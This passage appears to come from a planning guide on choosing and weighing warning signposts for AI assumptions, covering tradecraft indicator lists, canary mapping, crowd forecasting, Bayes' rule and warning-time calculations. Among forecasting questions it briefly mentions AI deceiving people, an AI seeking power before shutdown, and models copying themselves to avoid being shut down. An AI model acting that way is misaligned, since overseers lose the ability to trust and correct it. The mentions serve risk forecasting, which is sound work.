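Signposts for AI capabilities seem similar to the Army's technological signposts, but they often give less warning. An army has to build each new weapon and train soldiers to use it, while an AI developer can demonstrate a new ability in software and offer it to millions of people within weeks. Planners can look for two other delays. One is the time it takes to build data centres, which need land, permits and electricity contracts that outsiders can often see. The other is the time between a leading company's first demonstration of an ability and the point when a rival, or the maker of a model that anyone can download, first copies it. Planners can estimate this lag from past cases, though it could shrink. In either case they should avoid basing a threshold on one published benchmark, since models outgrow benchmarks quickly.

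Market signposts include prices, audited accounts and the number of companies still in business. They are usually harder to fake than claims about capability, but they describe what has already happened. Dewar's team borrowed some from Peter Schwartz, who had suggested signs that a book publisher could use to detect a rise in reading, including rising childhood literacy and new bookshops that survived for three years. The three-year condition delays the second sign but rules out shops that open on a fad. An AI planner could similarly ignore announcements of new model developers and count those still training their own models two years after they started.

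Diplomatic signposts, like the UN one, can have several explanations. The absence of a US signature on the 2025 Paris statement, for example, could reflect a dispute over wording, a change of government or a lasting refusal to cooperate. Acts that require a government to give something up are better evidence than speeches. A government that admits foreign inspectors to a data centre, for instance, gives up some secrecy.

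### Separate lists for competing outcomes

Intelligence analysts have a standard technique for ambiguous signs like these, called "Indicators or Signposts of Change". It is one of the methods in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual meant to help analysts cope with incomplete evidence and the limits of their own minds. Analysts who use the technique treat the two words in its name as interchangeable. It has four steps:

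1. Identify a set of competing hypotheses or scenarios.
2. For each one, make a separate list of the activities, statements or events that analysts would expect to see if it were coming true.
3. Review the lists regularly, update them and note which items are changing.
4. Judge which hypothesis is most likely from the number of its indicators that have changed.

In step 2, analysts start from the outcome and work backwards. For a protest, the list might include crowds gathering at a particular place and rallying calls on social media. Separate lists protect against a common mistake, because an analyst with a single list of signs of betrayal will find some of them in the conduct of almost any government, including a loyal one.

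Suppose a strategy assumes that rival governments will keep to an agreement limiting dangerous AI development. The assumption could hold, or it could fail openly or in secret:

| Outcome | What observers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Rivals keep to the agreement | They admit inspectors promptly, report their own accidents and discuss tighter limits |
| Rivals evade it in secret | They delay inspections, buy more chips than their declared data centres could use, and their leading researchers stop publishing |
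| Rivals leave it | Officials call the agreement unfair in public, demand new terms and skip meetings |

Attendance at the annual meeting would appear on both of the first two lists, so analysts cannot use it to tell which of those outcomes is under way. They should discard any sign that fits every outcome equally well, even if it is easy to observe.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the technique because it relies on counting indicators, as the wall-mounted board in Colorado Springs did. Analysts need some way to weigh the indicators, and they should not base a verdict on any single one, since a deceptive opponent might have planted it.

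The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion volume for military analysts, recommends these signposts because an analyst who covers the same subject for years may miss the significance of small changes. A list written at the outset preserves the original point of comparison. Anyone who follows AI closely runs the same risk, because each new model is only somewhat better than the last.

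The DIA volume also has two methods for filling the lists. In one, the adversary intentions matrix, the analyst lists an opponent's options, then the objective, benefits, risks and implications of each as the opponent would see them, and finally the signs that would show the opponent had chosen it. The analyst completes each column for every option before starting the next column, which makes it harder to build a case for a favoured option. This usually takes less than an hour. For the agreement above, the analyst would have to ask what a rival gains from secret evasion compared with leaving, and what it risks if inspectors find out.

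The other method is the event tree, a diagram of how events could unfold from a starting point. Its branches must not overlap, and together they must cover every reasonable possibility. Analysts define the events on each branch precisely enough to monitor, and write down what would show which way a decision went. According to the DIA volume, the method fails if the opponent picks an option nobody foresaw. A simple precaution is to also list surprising events that fit none of the branches. If that list grows, the tree is probably missing a branch.

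### Artificial canaries

These techniques work best when analysts already know roughly what comes before the event, but for AI capabilities analysts often do not. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way for experts to identify these early warning signs together. It calls them canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground to detect bad air.

Cremer and Whittlestone thought existing work gave governments little to watch. Surveys that asked experts when AI would reach some milestone did not reveal why the experts disagreed or what would change their minds. Other projects measured progress in many areas of AI without working out which areas mattered most. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to find the few milestones that would make many others possible.

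Their method starts with an event of concern and has three steps. In the first, organisers collect milestones from experts, asking each only about what that person knows. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI but knows the limits of the methods in daily use. A psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers treat overcoming each limitation as a milestone. They can begin with interviews and then survey a larger group to check which milestones it accepts.

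In the second step, the experts draw a causal graph. An arrow from milestone A to milestone B means at least that progress on A would allow further progress on B. The experts can also specify a stronger relationship, for example that B is impossible without A. They can draw individual graphs and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

The canaries are identified in the third step. They are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks on the only path to something important. Progress on a canary suggests that several other advances have become more likely.

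Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with election manipulation. They would begin by interviewing people who run online influence campaigns, including consultants and government organisations that operate fake accounts, because they know what limits their campaigns. One answer might be that voters stop talking to an automated account once they notice it is a machine. Language ability would then be the bottleneck, and the organisers would bring in language-processing researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists to map the milestones towards a more convincing account. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested sentiment analysis, the ability to detect the feeling behind a text, as a possible canary.

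Their other illustration went further. The event was high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the key cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what kept current methods from this level. She and Whittlestone turned the answers into milestones and drew the arrows themselves. For example, they supposed that handling abstract concepts comes before accounting for things that cannot be observed, which in turn comes before reasoning about causes. Their graph yielded three candidate canaries:

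- representations that separate the different features of an input and let a system recombine them, which they thought would support several other abilities, from forming concepts to using grammar and doing mathematics;
- flexible memory, meaning that a system can keep what it has learned and draw on it again when it applies, which would help it to go on learning and to revise old interpretations;
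- positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

None of the three is a signpost yet. Two researchers could look at the same model and disagree about whether it had flexible memory. A planner would still have to choose a test, a passing score and someone to run it. Cremer and Whittlestone also stressed that the arrows came from only two people. The method is meant to let a varied group argue about them.

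A deeper problem is that the method assumes a delay between a canary and the advances that follow it. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that the delay might be short, and in language it largely was. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than two years after their article, and it could classify sentiment, summarise documents and hold a convincing conversation with one underlying model. Someone watching sentiment analysis for a warning of persuasive chatbots would have had little time to act.

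Cremer and Whittlestone also noted that a good map of milestones could help researchers reach them faster. Organisers could reduce that risk by keeping the map private, but then canaries could not give citizens something concrete to deliberate about before a technology arrived, which was one of the method's purposes. Cremer and Whittlestone preferred false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary. A low threshold makes more sense when the response is a public discussion than when it is an expensive law.

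The article ended by calling for a practical test. A 2024 book reprinted it with that call unchanged, and no full trial appears to have followed. The method is still worth using for the event tables from step 2 of assumption-based planning, because each event in them needs a chain of earlier events.

### Future Indices

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, instead began with broad future scenarios and looked for existing statistics that would change as each one approached. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes this method and applies it to 2025.

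They varied two conditions, tension between the United States and China and the fortunes of the American AI industry. This gave four combinations, of which they dropped the one with falling tension and a declining industry as unlikely. The three remaining scenarios were:

- Tense Economic-Security Balance, in which tensions rise and the AI industry booms;
- Virtually Integrated, in which tensions fall, the industry booms and much work becomes remote;
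- Domestic & Securitized, in which tensions rise, the industry declines and it leans on defence money.

CSET broke each scenario into predictors, the trends that would come before it, and found metrics for each predictor. Rising tension, for example, can't be measured directly, so CSET approximated it with trade between the United States and China, the number of "O" visas issued to Chinese citizens, American public opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. CSET then asked the users of Foretell, its public forecasting site, to predict each metric. The site had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields.

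The measure that came out was the trend departure, meaning how far the crowd's forecast differed from a simple projection of past data. To compare metrics that fluctuate by different amounts, Page and colleagues divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval:

trend departure = (gap between forecast and projection) ÷ (width of the interval)

The same formula works for past years if the actual figure replaces the forecast. In 2019, trade between the two countries was $560 billion, $109 billion below the projection. The interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 109 ÷ 71, or about 1.5. For 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. That gap is larger in dollars, but the unusual 2019 result had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only about 0.9.

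The four tension metrics scored 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average about 0.6. If trade had half the weight, airspace incursions a tenth and the other two a fifth each, the average would be about 0.8. Page and colleagues concluded that the crowd expected more tension and more defence spending on AI than past trends implied, which favoured the two tense scenarios over Virtually Integrated. Commercial investment in AI, which would distinguish between those two scenarios, departed from its past trend by only 0.2.

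They sensibly did not add up the predictors into one score for each scenario, because this would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of metrics. For example, job advertisements for remote software engineers had a departure of 5.2, far above any other predictor's, when the pandemic had sent office workers home. With equal weights, that one metric would have put the Virtually Integrated scenario well ahead.

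The crowd was also wrong about one of its main warnings. The US Census Bureau later put trade with China in 2021 at more than $650 billion, almost exactly matching the simple projection and far from the crowd's forecast. This was only one miss, and when CSET analysed the first 16 metric questions to resolve, it thought crowd forecasting might be an effective way to spot departures from trend, though it called this an early result. Page and colleagues also assumed that forecasters act in good faith, and warned that people who wanted a particular policy could distort the forecasts.

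CSET also tried the approach on the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. It wanted to leave readers with a record of what people had expected, so that surprises would stand out. In January 2022, according to CSET, Foretell joined a larger forecasting programme for the US government, which ran at the University of Maryland under the name INFER. RAND (2024) relaunched INFER as the RAND Forecasting Initiative in September 2024, with the goal of becoming the world's leading crowd forecaster on critical US policy questions. In December 2025, *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight* (Dictus, 2025) introduced the initiative's methods to government planners. RAND has since closed the initiative and left a read-only archive.

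Some of the thinking behind the site continues in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which presents forecasting as a complement to established intelligence techniques such as scenario planning. But a planner who had relied on the site to track a metric would now need another source, which is a practical reason to prefer signposts based on data that an institution already publishes for its own purposes.

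### A checklist, and three signposts rewritten

Planners can put these questions to each proposed signpost:

- Which assumption does it concern, and which way of failing?
- Would people who disagree about policy agree on whether it had happened?
- Who would gain by faking or hiding it, and what would that cost them?
- How long before the failure would it appear?
- Who will look for it, where and how often?
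- Would it also appear if the assumption were holding?
- Will the measure still mean the same thing at the deadline?

The last question reflects a requirement in IrregularChat Wiki's *Indicators* that an indicator be stable as well as observable, valid and reliable. *Indicators* is an unsigned guide that draws on a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson. If a signpost's deadline passes without the sign appearing, planners have modest evidence that the assumption is holding, and they have to decide whether to renew or replace the signpost.

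Strategy papers often use weak signposts like those below. The numbers in the strong versions are illustrative, and a planner should adjust them to the plan.

| Assumption | Weak signpost | Strong signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal dangerous abilities before release | Safety tests are falling behind | By 31 December 2027, the UK's AI Security Institute or a developer reports that a model already on sale has a dangerous ability that the developer's tests before release had missed |
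| Only a few companies can train the strongest models | Training is getting cheaper | By 30 June 2027, a company that has raised under $500 million matches the best model of six months earlier on four of five tests run by the research institute Epoch AI |
| Rival governments will keep cooperating | Relations over AI are getting worse | By 31 December 2027, 12 months in a row pass without the US State Department or China's foreign ministry publishing a record of an official meeting on AI risk |

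The testing signpost is clear but comes late, because the model is already on sale. Planners should pair it with an earlier one, such as an outside tester finding much stronger abilities in an unreleased model than its developer did.

The market signpost depends on a tester with no stake in the result, which makes it harder for the company to exaggerate. It could still mislead if the company had trained its model on a stronger model's answers. The result would then show that the company could copy the leaders cheaply, but not that it could overtake them. A planner who cares about the difference should ask for evidence of how the company trained the model.

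The diplomatic signpost relies on two governments that have different reasons to publicise or conceal a meeting, so both would have to conceal it to keep it secret. They might do so if talks had become sensitive, and the signpost would then give a false alarm. After a year without a reported meeting, a planner should therefore ask officials on both sides what is happening before changing the plan.

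## Judging how much a sign tells you

A planner with a good list of signposts still has to decide how far to change their mind when one appears. Suppose a strategy assumes that companies' tests catch dangerous abilities before release, and a company announces that its new model has passed every test. The company would announce this whether its tests worked or had missed something, so the announcement is almost no evidence about the assumption.

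The diagnostic value of a sign is how many times more likely it is to appear if the assumption is failing than if it is holding. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. A sign that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and gives no evidence about the assumption, even if it looks alarming.

### Bayes' rule

Planners can use Bayes' rule to combine a sign with what they believed before seeing it. The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A 20 percent chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

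odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (chance of the sign if the assumption is failing ÷ chance of the sign if it is holding)

Suppose a planner assumes that only a handful of companies can train the strongest models, and gives this assumption a 20 percent chance of failing within two years. One sign of failure would be a little-known company matching the leaders on a public test. The planner expects to see this in 80 percent of cases where the assumption is failing, but also in 30 percent of cases where it is holding, because some companies train their models on the test questions. Seeing the sign therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, which raises them from 0.25 to about 0.67, a 40 percent chance.

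In 100 imagined futures, an assumption fails in 20 and holds in 80. A warning sign appears in 16 of the 20 failures and in 24 of the other 80 futures, so 16 of the 40 futures with the sign are failures. When the sign appears, the chance of failure is therefore 40 percent, and the assumption is still more likely to hold than to fail. Concluding that the chance is 80 percent, because 80 percent of failures show the sign, ignores the 24 futures in which the sign appears and the assumption holds.

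### Signs that agree, conflict or fail to appear

Now a university laboratory reproduces a much cheaper training method. Suppose this sign is as strong as the test score and independent of it, meaning that neither makes the other more likely once we know whether the assumption is failing. It appears in 80 percent of the 16 futures where the assumption fails and 30 percent of the 24 where it holds, which leaves 12.8 and 7.2 futures. The chance of failure is now 12.8 out of 20, or 64 percent.

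If the new sign is only a newspaper story about the same test score, the chance stays at 40 percent, because the story would follow the score in all 40 futures.

Most pairs of signs fall between these extremes. Suppose the same company also scores well on another public test. A company that trained on one set of questions has probably trained on others, so the planner might expect the second good score in 90 percent of the 16 failing futures and 60 percent of the 24 holding ones. The ratio is only 1.5, and the chance rises to 50 percent. Planners should therefore ask how likely each new sign was given everything they had already seen, instead of just counting signs.

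Some signs point the other way and have a ratio below 1. Suppose an audit shows that the little-known company spent as much on training as the leaders, and planners would expect such a finding in 15 percent of failing cases and 40 percent of holding cases. The ratio is 0.375, which exactly cancels the effect of the test score and returns the chance to 20 percent.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If two years pass and no little-known company matches the leaders, the chance that the plan fails drops from 20 percent to about 7, because the sign would be missing in 20 percent of futures where the plan fails and 70 percent of those where it holds. This works only if someone was looking for the sign. If the planner's staff would notice it only half the time, not seeing it lowers the chance of failure only to 15 percent.

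People who fake or hide signs change the ratio. Suppose that, when the assumption holds, companies seeking investment fake a matching score in half the cases where there would otherwise be none. The sign then appears in 65 percent of holding cases, and seeing it raises the chance of failure only from 20 to 24 percent. Or suppose nobody fakes anything, but a company that has found a cheap method keeps it secret half the time. Seeing no sign then lowers the chance of failure only from 20 to 18 percent.

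Planners can allow for deception by estimating how often it would happen, even if they haven't caught anyone faking a sign. Few companies would fake a sign that hurts them, such as an admission that their tests missed a dangerous ability.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

*Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the RAND researcher Roberta Wohlstetter, is the classic account of how hard it is to weigh signs before the event. Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, even though its intelligence services could read secret Japanese codes. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or conflicting evidence around it "noise". In her view, analysts had the signals but could not pick them out.

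According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, American intelligence had identified Pearl Harbor as a possible target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Much of the evidence therefore had a high likelihood ratio for whether Japan would soon attack somebody, but a ratio near 1 for whether it would attack Hawaii.

Earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, which lowered the Americans' guard. This was partly reasonable, since each false alarm is evidence that such signs also appear when no attack is coming. But it is a mistake to extend the same distrust to a different kind of sign that has never given a false alarm.

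American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blames a "poverty of expectations", a habit of watching a few familiar dangers. Someone who gives a danger a 1 percent chance and then sees two independent signs as strong as those in the training example ends up below 7 percent, while someone who begins at 20 percent reaches 64 percent. Planners who give a danger no chance will never learn from any sign of it, because zero times any ratio is zero.

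Wohlstetter also noted that signals become clear after the event, which is another reason for planners to write down both likelihoods when they choose a sign.

### Checking indicators against several scenarios

Bayes' rule also works with more than two possibilities. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later study that revisits Pearl Harbor, describes how an analyst can update the probabilities of several scenarios as signals arrive, whether the signals are independent or correlated. Few planning teams will do this much arithmetic for every sign on a long list.

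Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, both former CIA officers, describe a quicker check in their handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts draw a grid with the scenarios across the top and the indicators down the side. They rate how likely each indicator is to appear in its home scenario, the one it was meant to detect, and then in each of the others, on a scale from highly likely to highly unlikely. An indicator scores well if it is likely in its home scenario and unlikely in the others. The analysts then rank the indicators, drop the weakest and look for new ones if a scenario has too few left.

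The idea behind the grid also appears in Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012). The presentation lists uniqueness among the qualities of a good indicator. The grid below applies the check to the imagined agreement limiting dangerous AI development:

| Indicator | Rivals keep to it | Rivals evade it in secret | Rivals leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials attend the annual meeting | Highly likely | Highly likely | Unlikely |
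| Inspections start late | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Chip purchases exceed what declared data centres could use | Unlikely | Highly likely | Could happen |
| Officials publicly call the agreement unfair | Could happen | Unlikely | Highly likely |

Late inspections warn that something is wrong, but they do not show whether a party is evading an agreement or leaving it. Analysts who also watch for public complaints can often tell which, which is why Pherson Associates uses the word "diagnostic" for sets of indicators as well as single ones.

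Verbal ratings are quick but vague. One analyst may call a sign "unlikely" outside its home scenario and mean 5 percent, while another means 25 percent. If the sign appears in 80 percent of cases in its home scenario, the ratio of the two probabilities is 16 for the first analyst and 3.2 for the second. A team should put percentages on the few indicators that matter most.

### The Conditional Trees study

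The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which signs would be most informative about the danger from AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked which events in the coming decades would change estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, counting a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The team found the experts through its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10 percent. Each interviewee gave an estimate, then named events that would change it, usually at three successive dates. Each event had to have at least a 10 percent chance of happening. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with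 precise conditions, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the best questions.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The team shortlisted 13 questions based on these answers and a ranking by colleagues who stood in for worried experts. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, while 11 experts each answered three or six chosen at random. For every question, respondents estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk of extinction if it did.

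The team scored questions by value of information, which is how much a person's uncertainty should shrink, on average, once they learn the answer. In the equivalent form used by Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, the formula is:

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the current chance of the feared outcome, q is the chance that the event happens, p₁ is the chance of the outcome if the event happens, and p₀ is the chance of the outcome if it doesn't. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x) measures uncertainty, which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. McCaslin and colleagues reported the result as a share of the maximum possible, so a perfect sign would score 100 percent.

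This score is low for signs that rarely appear. The matching test score in the training example removes about 17 percent of the planner's uncertainty on average. A confession that appears in 5 percent of failing cases and 0.1 percent of holding ones has a ratio of 50, but it removes less than 3 percent on average because the planner will probably never see it.

The experts initially put the extinction risk at 17 percent on average and the superforecasters at 0.25 percent. The table shows five of the events they judged. Each multiplier is the average factor by which an event would change a person's estimate of the risk.

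| Event | Superforecasters' multiplier | Superforecasters' score | Experts' multiplier | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| By 2030, a costly incident shows that a top laboratory's AI deceived people | 3.2 | 0.98% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| By 2030, experts think an extinction-level pathogen will be feasible and cheap to make | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
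| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that sought power | 2.4 | 1.59% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned (reliably pursuing what its makers intend) | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

Experts would hardly react to the deception incident, alarming as it sounds, because they already gave it a 66 percent chance. An event with that probability can multiply a risk estimate by at most 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5, because the estimate already includes most of the danger the event could reveal.

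The superforecasters' multiplier of 13.4 comes mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Three of the other seven would not have changed their estimates. The differences between individual questions were not statistically significant in either group.

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were rated more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.10). Users of those websites mostly choose questions because they are interesting in themselves, such as whether a language model will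 win at chess, so the popular questions were easy to outscore. The result is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but weaker evidence that these particular interview questions are the right ones.

The score also measures only how far people expect to change their minds. It cannot show that the event really precedes a catastrophe.

Seven superforecasters later judged all 16 combinations of their four top events happening or not. They would multiply their risk estimate by 10.7 if all four happened and by 0.3 if none did. Multiplying the average factors for the four events judged separately gives more than 1,000, which would push the risk above 100 percent. The comparison is rough, because the team averaged the two sets differently and two people had raised their estimates in the meantime, but it illustrates how badly planners can go wrong if they treat overlapping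 signs as independent.

The process was laborious, and the team suggested that language models could do some of the work. Dai and colleagues have since tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model proposed an event that should resolve within 30 days, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved when the event resolved. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Better models scored higher, so newer ones may do well, but the models in these tests were much worse at finding informative signs than at writing plausible ones.

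### What would move sceptics and worried experts

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find the events by 2030 that would change their beliefs most. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The question they expected to narrow their disagreement most was whether independent testers would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

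The sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger and gave little weight to theoretical arguments. The groups could also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The worried experts said a series of escalating AI disasters would make them less afraid of a final catastrophe, because they expected governments to react. A planner who lists "a major AI accident" as a signpost therefore has to say which assumption it is meant to test, since it would weaken an assumption that AI is safe and might strengthen one that governments will act.

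Argument alone seems to do little to change people's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed such risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views.

Events may do more to change forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares estimates that the institute's regular expert panel made in mid-2025 with new ones made nine months later, after much further progress. Both sets rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference between them by about half. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress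 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had. If that is right, they had more to correct. Even so, 74 percent of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their original forecast. These forecasts are about impact, and people can expect more impact without expecting more danger.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities and were equally likely, learning that progress had been rapid would raise the chance from 3 percent to 5. That is a modest change for a sign that many strategists treat as decisive. The same experts gave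 a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Because they already consider such an event likely, seeing one happen could multiply their estimate of the larger catastrophe by at most 1.6.

### When the likelihoods are guesses

Planners have no past cases to count for unprecedented events such as AI escaping human control, so the likelihoods they use in Bayes' rule are judgements. The table below repeats the training example with different judgements. The sign still appears in 80 percent of failing cases, and each cell gives the chance of failure once the sign has appeared.

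| Chance of failure before the sign | Sign appears in 10% of holding cases | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 12% | 7% |
| 20% | 67% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 89% | 73% | 57% |

The estimated chance of failure given the sign ranges from 7 to 89 percent, even though every input is defensible. The share of failing cases that show the sign matters less here. If the starting chance of failure is 20 percent and the sign appears in 30 percent of holding cases, the estimate is 33 percent when the sign appears in 60 percent of failing cases, 40 percent when it appears in 80 percent, and 44 percent when it appears in 95 percent.

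Planners can often research the more important number, the rate of false alarms, because any sign that appeared while the assumption held was a false alarm, or at least an early one. For example, a planner can count how many little-known companies have matched the leaders on a public test in the past five years and how many of those then caught up with them. The count could mislead if the field has changed since, but it is better than a guess.

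AI systems might eventually give better judgements of how much a sign tells you. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The first remaining challenge he lists is conditional forecasting, which means estimating how one event would change the chance of another. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects conditional forecasts from AI models on a dashboard it launched in September 2026 (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026), asking them how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Nobody can yet score the answers for catastrophes that have never happened.

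Until then, planners should report ranges. CSET illustrates the reason with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a single figure would hide the uncertainty about those three sides. A planner who starts with a 20 percent chance of failure, and believes only that the sign appears in 10 to 60 percent of holding cases, should report a new chance of between 25 and 67 percent.

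## Deciding whether to act now or wait for warning

A sign can have high diagnostic value and still come too late. A company that discovers a break-in after thieves have copied its model has strong evidence of the theft but can do little about it. Planners therefore compare warning time with response time. Warning time runs from the first usable sign that an assumption is failing until the assumption fails. Response time runs from the order to act until the action takes effect.

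### The warning-time tree

For each action, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption it concerns could fail, how well planners can foresee the failure, and how long the action will take to work. They then reduce the decision to a small logic tree. Planners first ask whether there will be any warning. If so, they ask whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If not, they ask whether the action would still help if started after the assumption had clearly failed.

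| Will there be warning? | Is there enough time? | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the warning is longer than the response | Wait for the warning | A rival's data centre takes three years to build in plain view, and a new round of talks takes one year to arrange |
| Yes | No, the response is longer than the warning | Consider acting now | Tests suggest that a dangerous ability is 16 months away, and a law takes 18 months to start working |
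| No | Yes, the action works quickly even after the failure | Wait for the failure | A company finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on its own servers, and can switch it off within hours |
| No | No, the action would come too late | Consider acting now | Thieves publish a leading model overnight, and nobody can recall the copies |

Dewar's team tells leaders only to "consider" acting because it leaves the final choice to them. Taking every action at once would not necessarily be wrong, but few organisations could afford it, so leaders still have to weigh the cost. If preparing costs £2 million and being unprepared would cost £100 million more, preparing is worth the money whenever the chance of failure is above 2 percent.

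The tree leaves out the question of how soon the assumption could fail because planners have already used the answer in step 2. There they dropped the few assumptions about AI that should hold for much longer than the preparations would take.

Planners should also count the time before an action can begin. Army budgets were settled two years ahead, so even the Army's most urgent new action could not begin for at least two years. A ministry whose budget is settled until next April should likewise add the months until then to its response time.

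Planners can partly control response time. Dewar's team uses the example of a picnic that rain might spoil. Before any rain falls, the hosts clear a space indoors and decide who will carry what, but they move the table only when the rain starts. Suppose a regulator needs eight months for a law to pass, then six to recruit staff and four to write its testing rules. If it recruits a small team and drafts the rules now, it can respond about eight months after a warning instead of 18. Doing the slow, cheap parts early can make it possible to wait for a warning when it otherwise would not be.

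### How much warning a growing measure gives

Some signposts are measures that grow steadily, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. If a measure doubles at regular intervals, planners can calculate how long it will take to reach the threshold at which their assumption fails:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The number of doublings left before an indicator reaches its threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current value. In a hypothetical example, AI systems can complete software projects that would take a skilled person 10 hours, and a plan will fail when they can complete projects of 160 hours, about a working month. The threshold is 16 times the current value, or four doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, 16 months remain, so a response that takes 18 months would be two months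 late even if it began today.

The formula also gives the latest safe point to start the response. Eighteen months is four and a half doublings, so that point came when the measure was at 160 ÷ 2^4.5, or about 7 hours. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times.

| Doubling time | Warning time from 10 hours | Result of starting an 18-month response now | Measure at the last safe start |
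|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 6 months to spare | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 16 months | 2 months late | 7 hours |
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months late | 2.5 hours |
| 2 months | 8 months | 10 months late | 19 minutes |

At the fastest pace, a government would have had to start work when AI systems could manage only 19-minute tasks. Few legislators would have seen that as a reason for a new law.

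Delays in measurement shorten the warning. If testers take three months to run their tests and publish the results, a figure of 10 hours is already three months old when it appears, and 13 months remain instead of 16. Infrequent testing can shorten it further. With annual assessments, the measure might pass 10 hours the day after a test. The next test would come 12 months later and its results three months after that, leaving one month. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

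The formula fails if growth speeds up. If each doubling in the example took 10 percent less time than the one before, the four doublings would take 13.8 months instead of 16. Growth could speed up if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, so planners should keep re-estimating the doubling time. They also need a test on which scores can still rise, because a test can no longer show how fast models are improving once they score near the maximum. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

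Planners will rarely know the threshold exactly. If the plan could fail anywhere between 80 and 320 hours, they will have between 12 and 20 months of warning, and a response that takes 18 months may arrive too late. If a late response would do serious harm, planners should assume they have 12 months.

### Shaping and hedging

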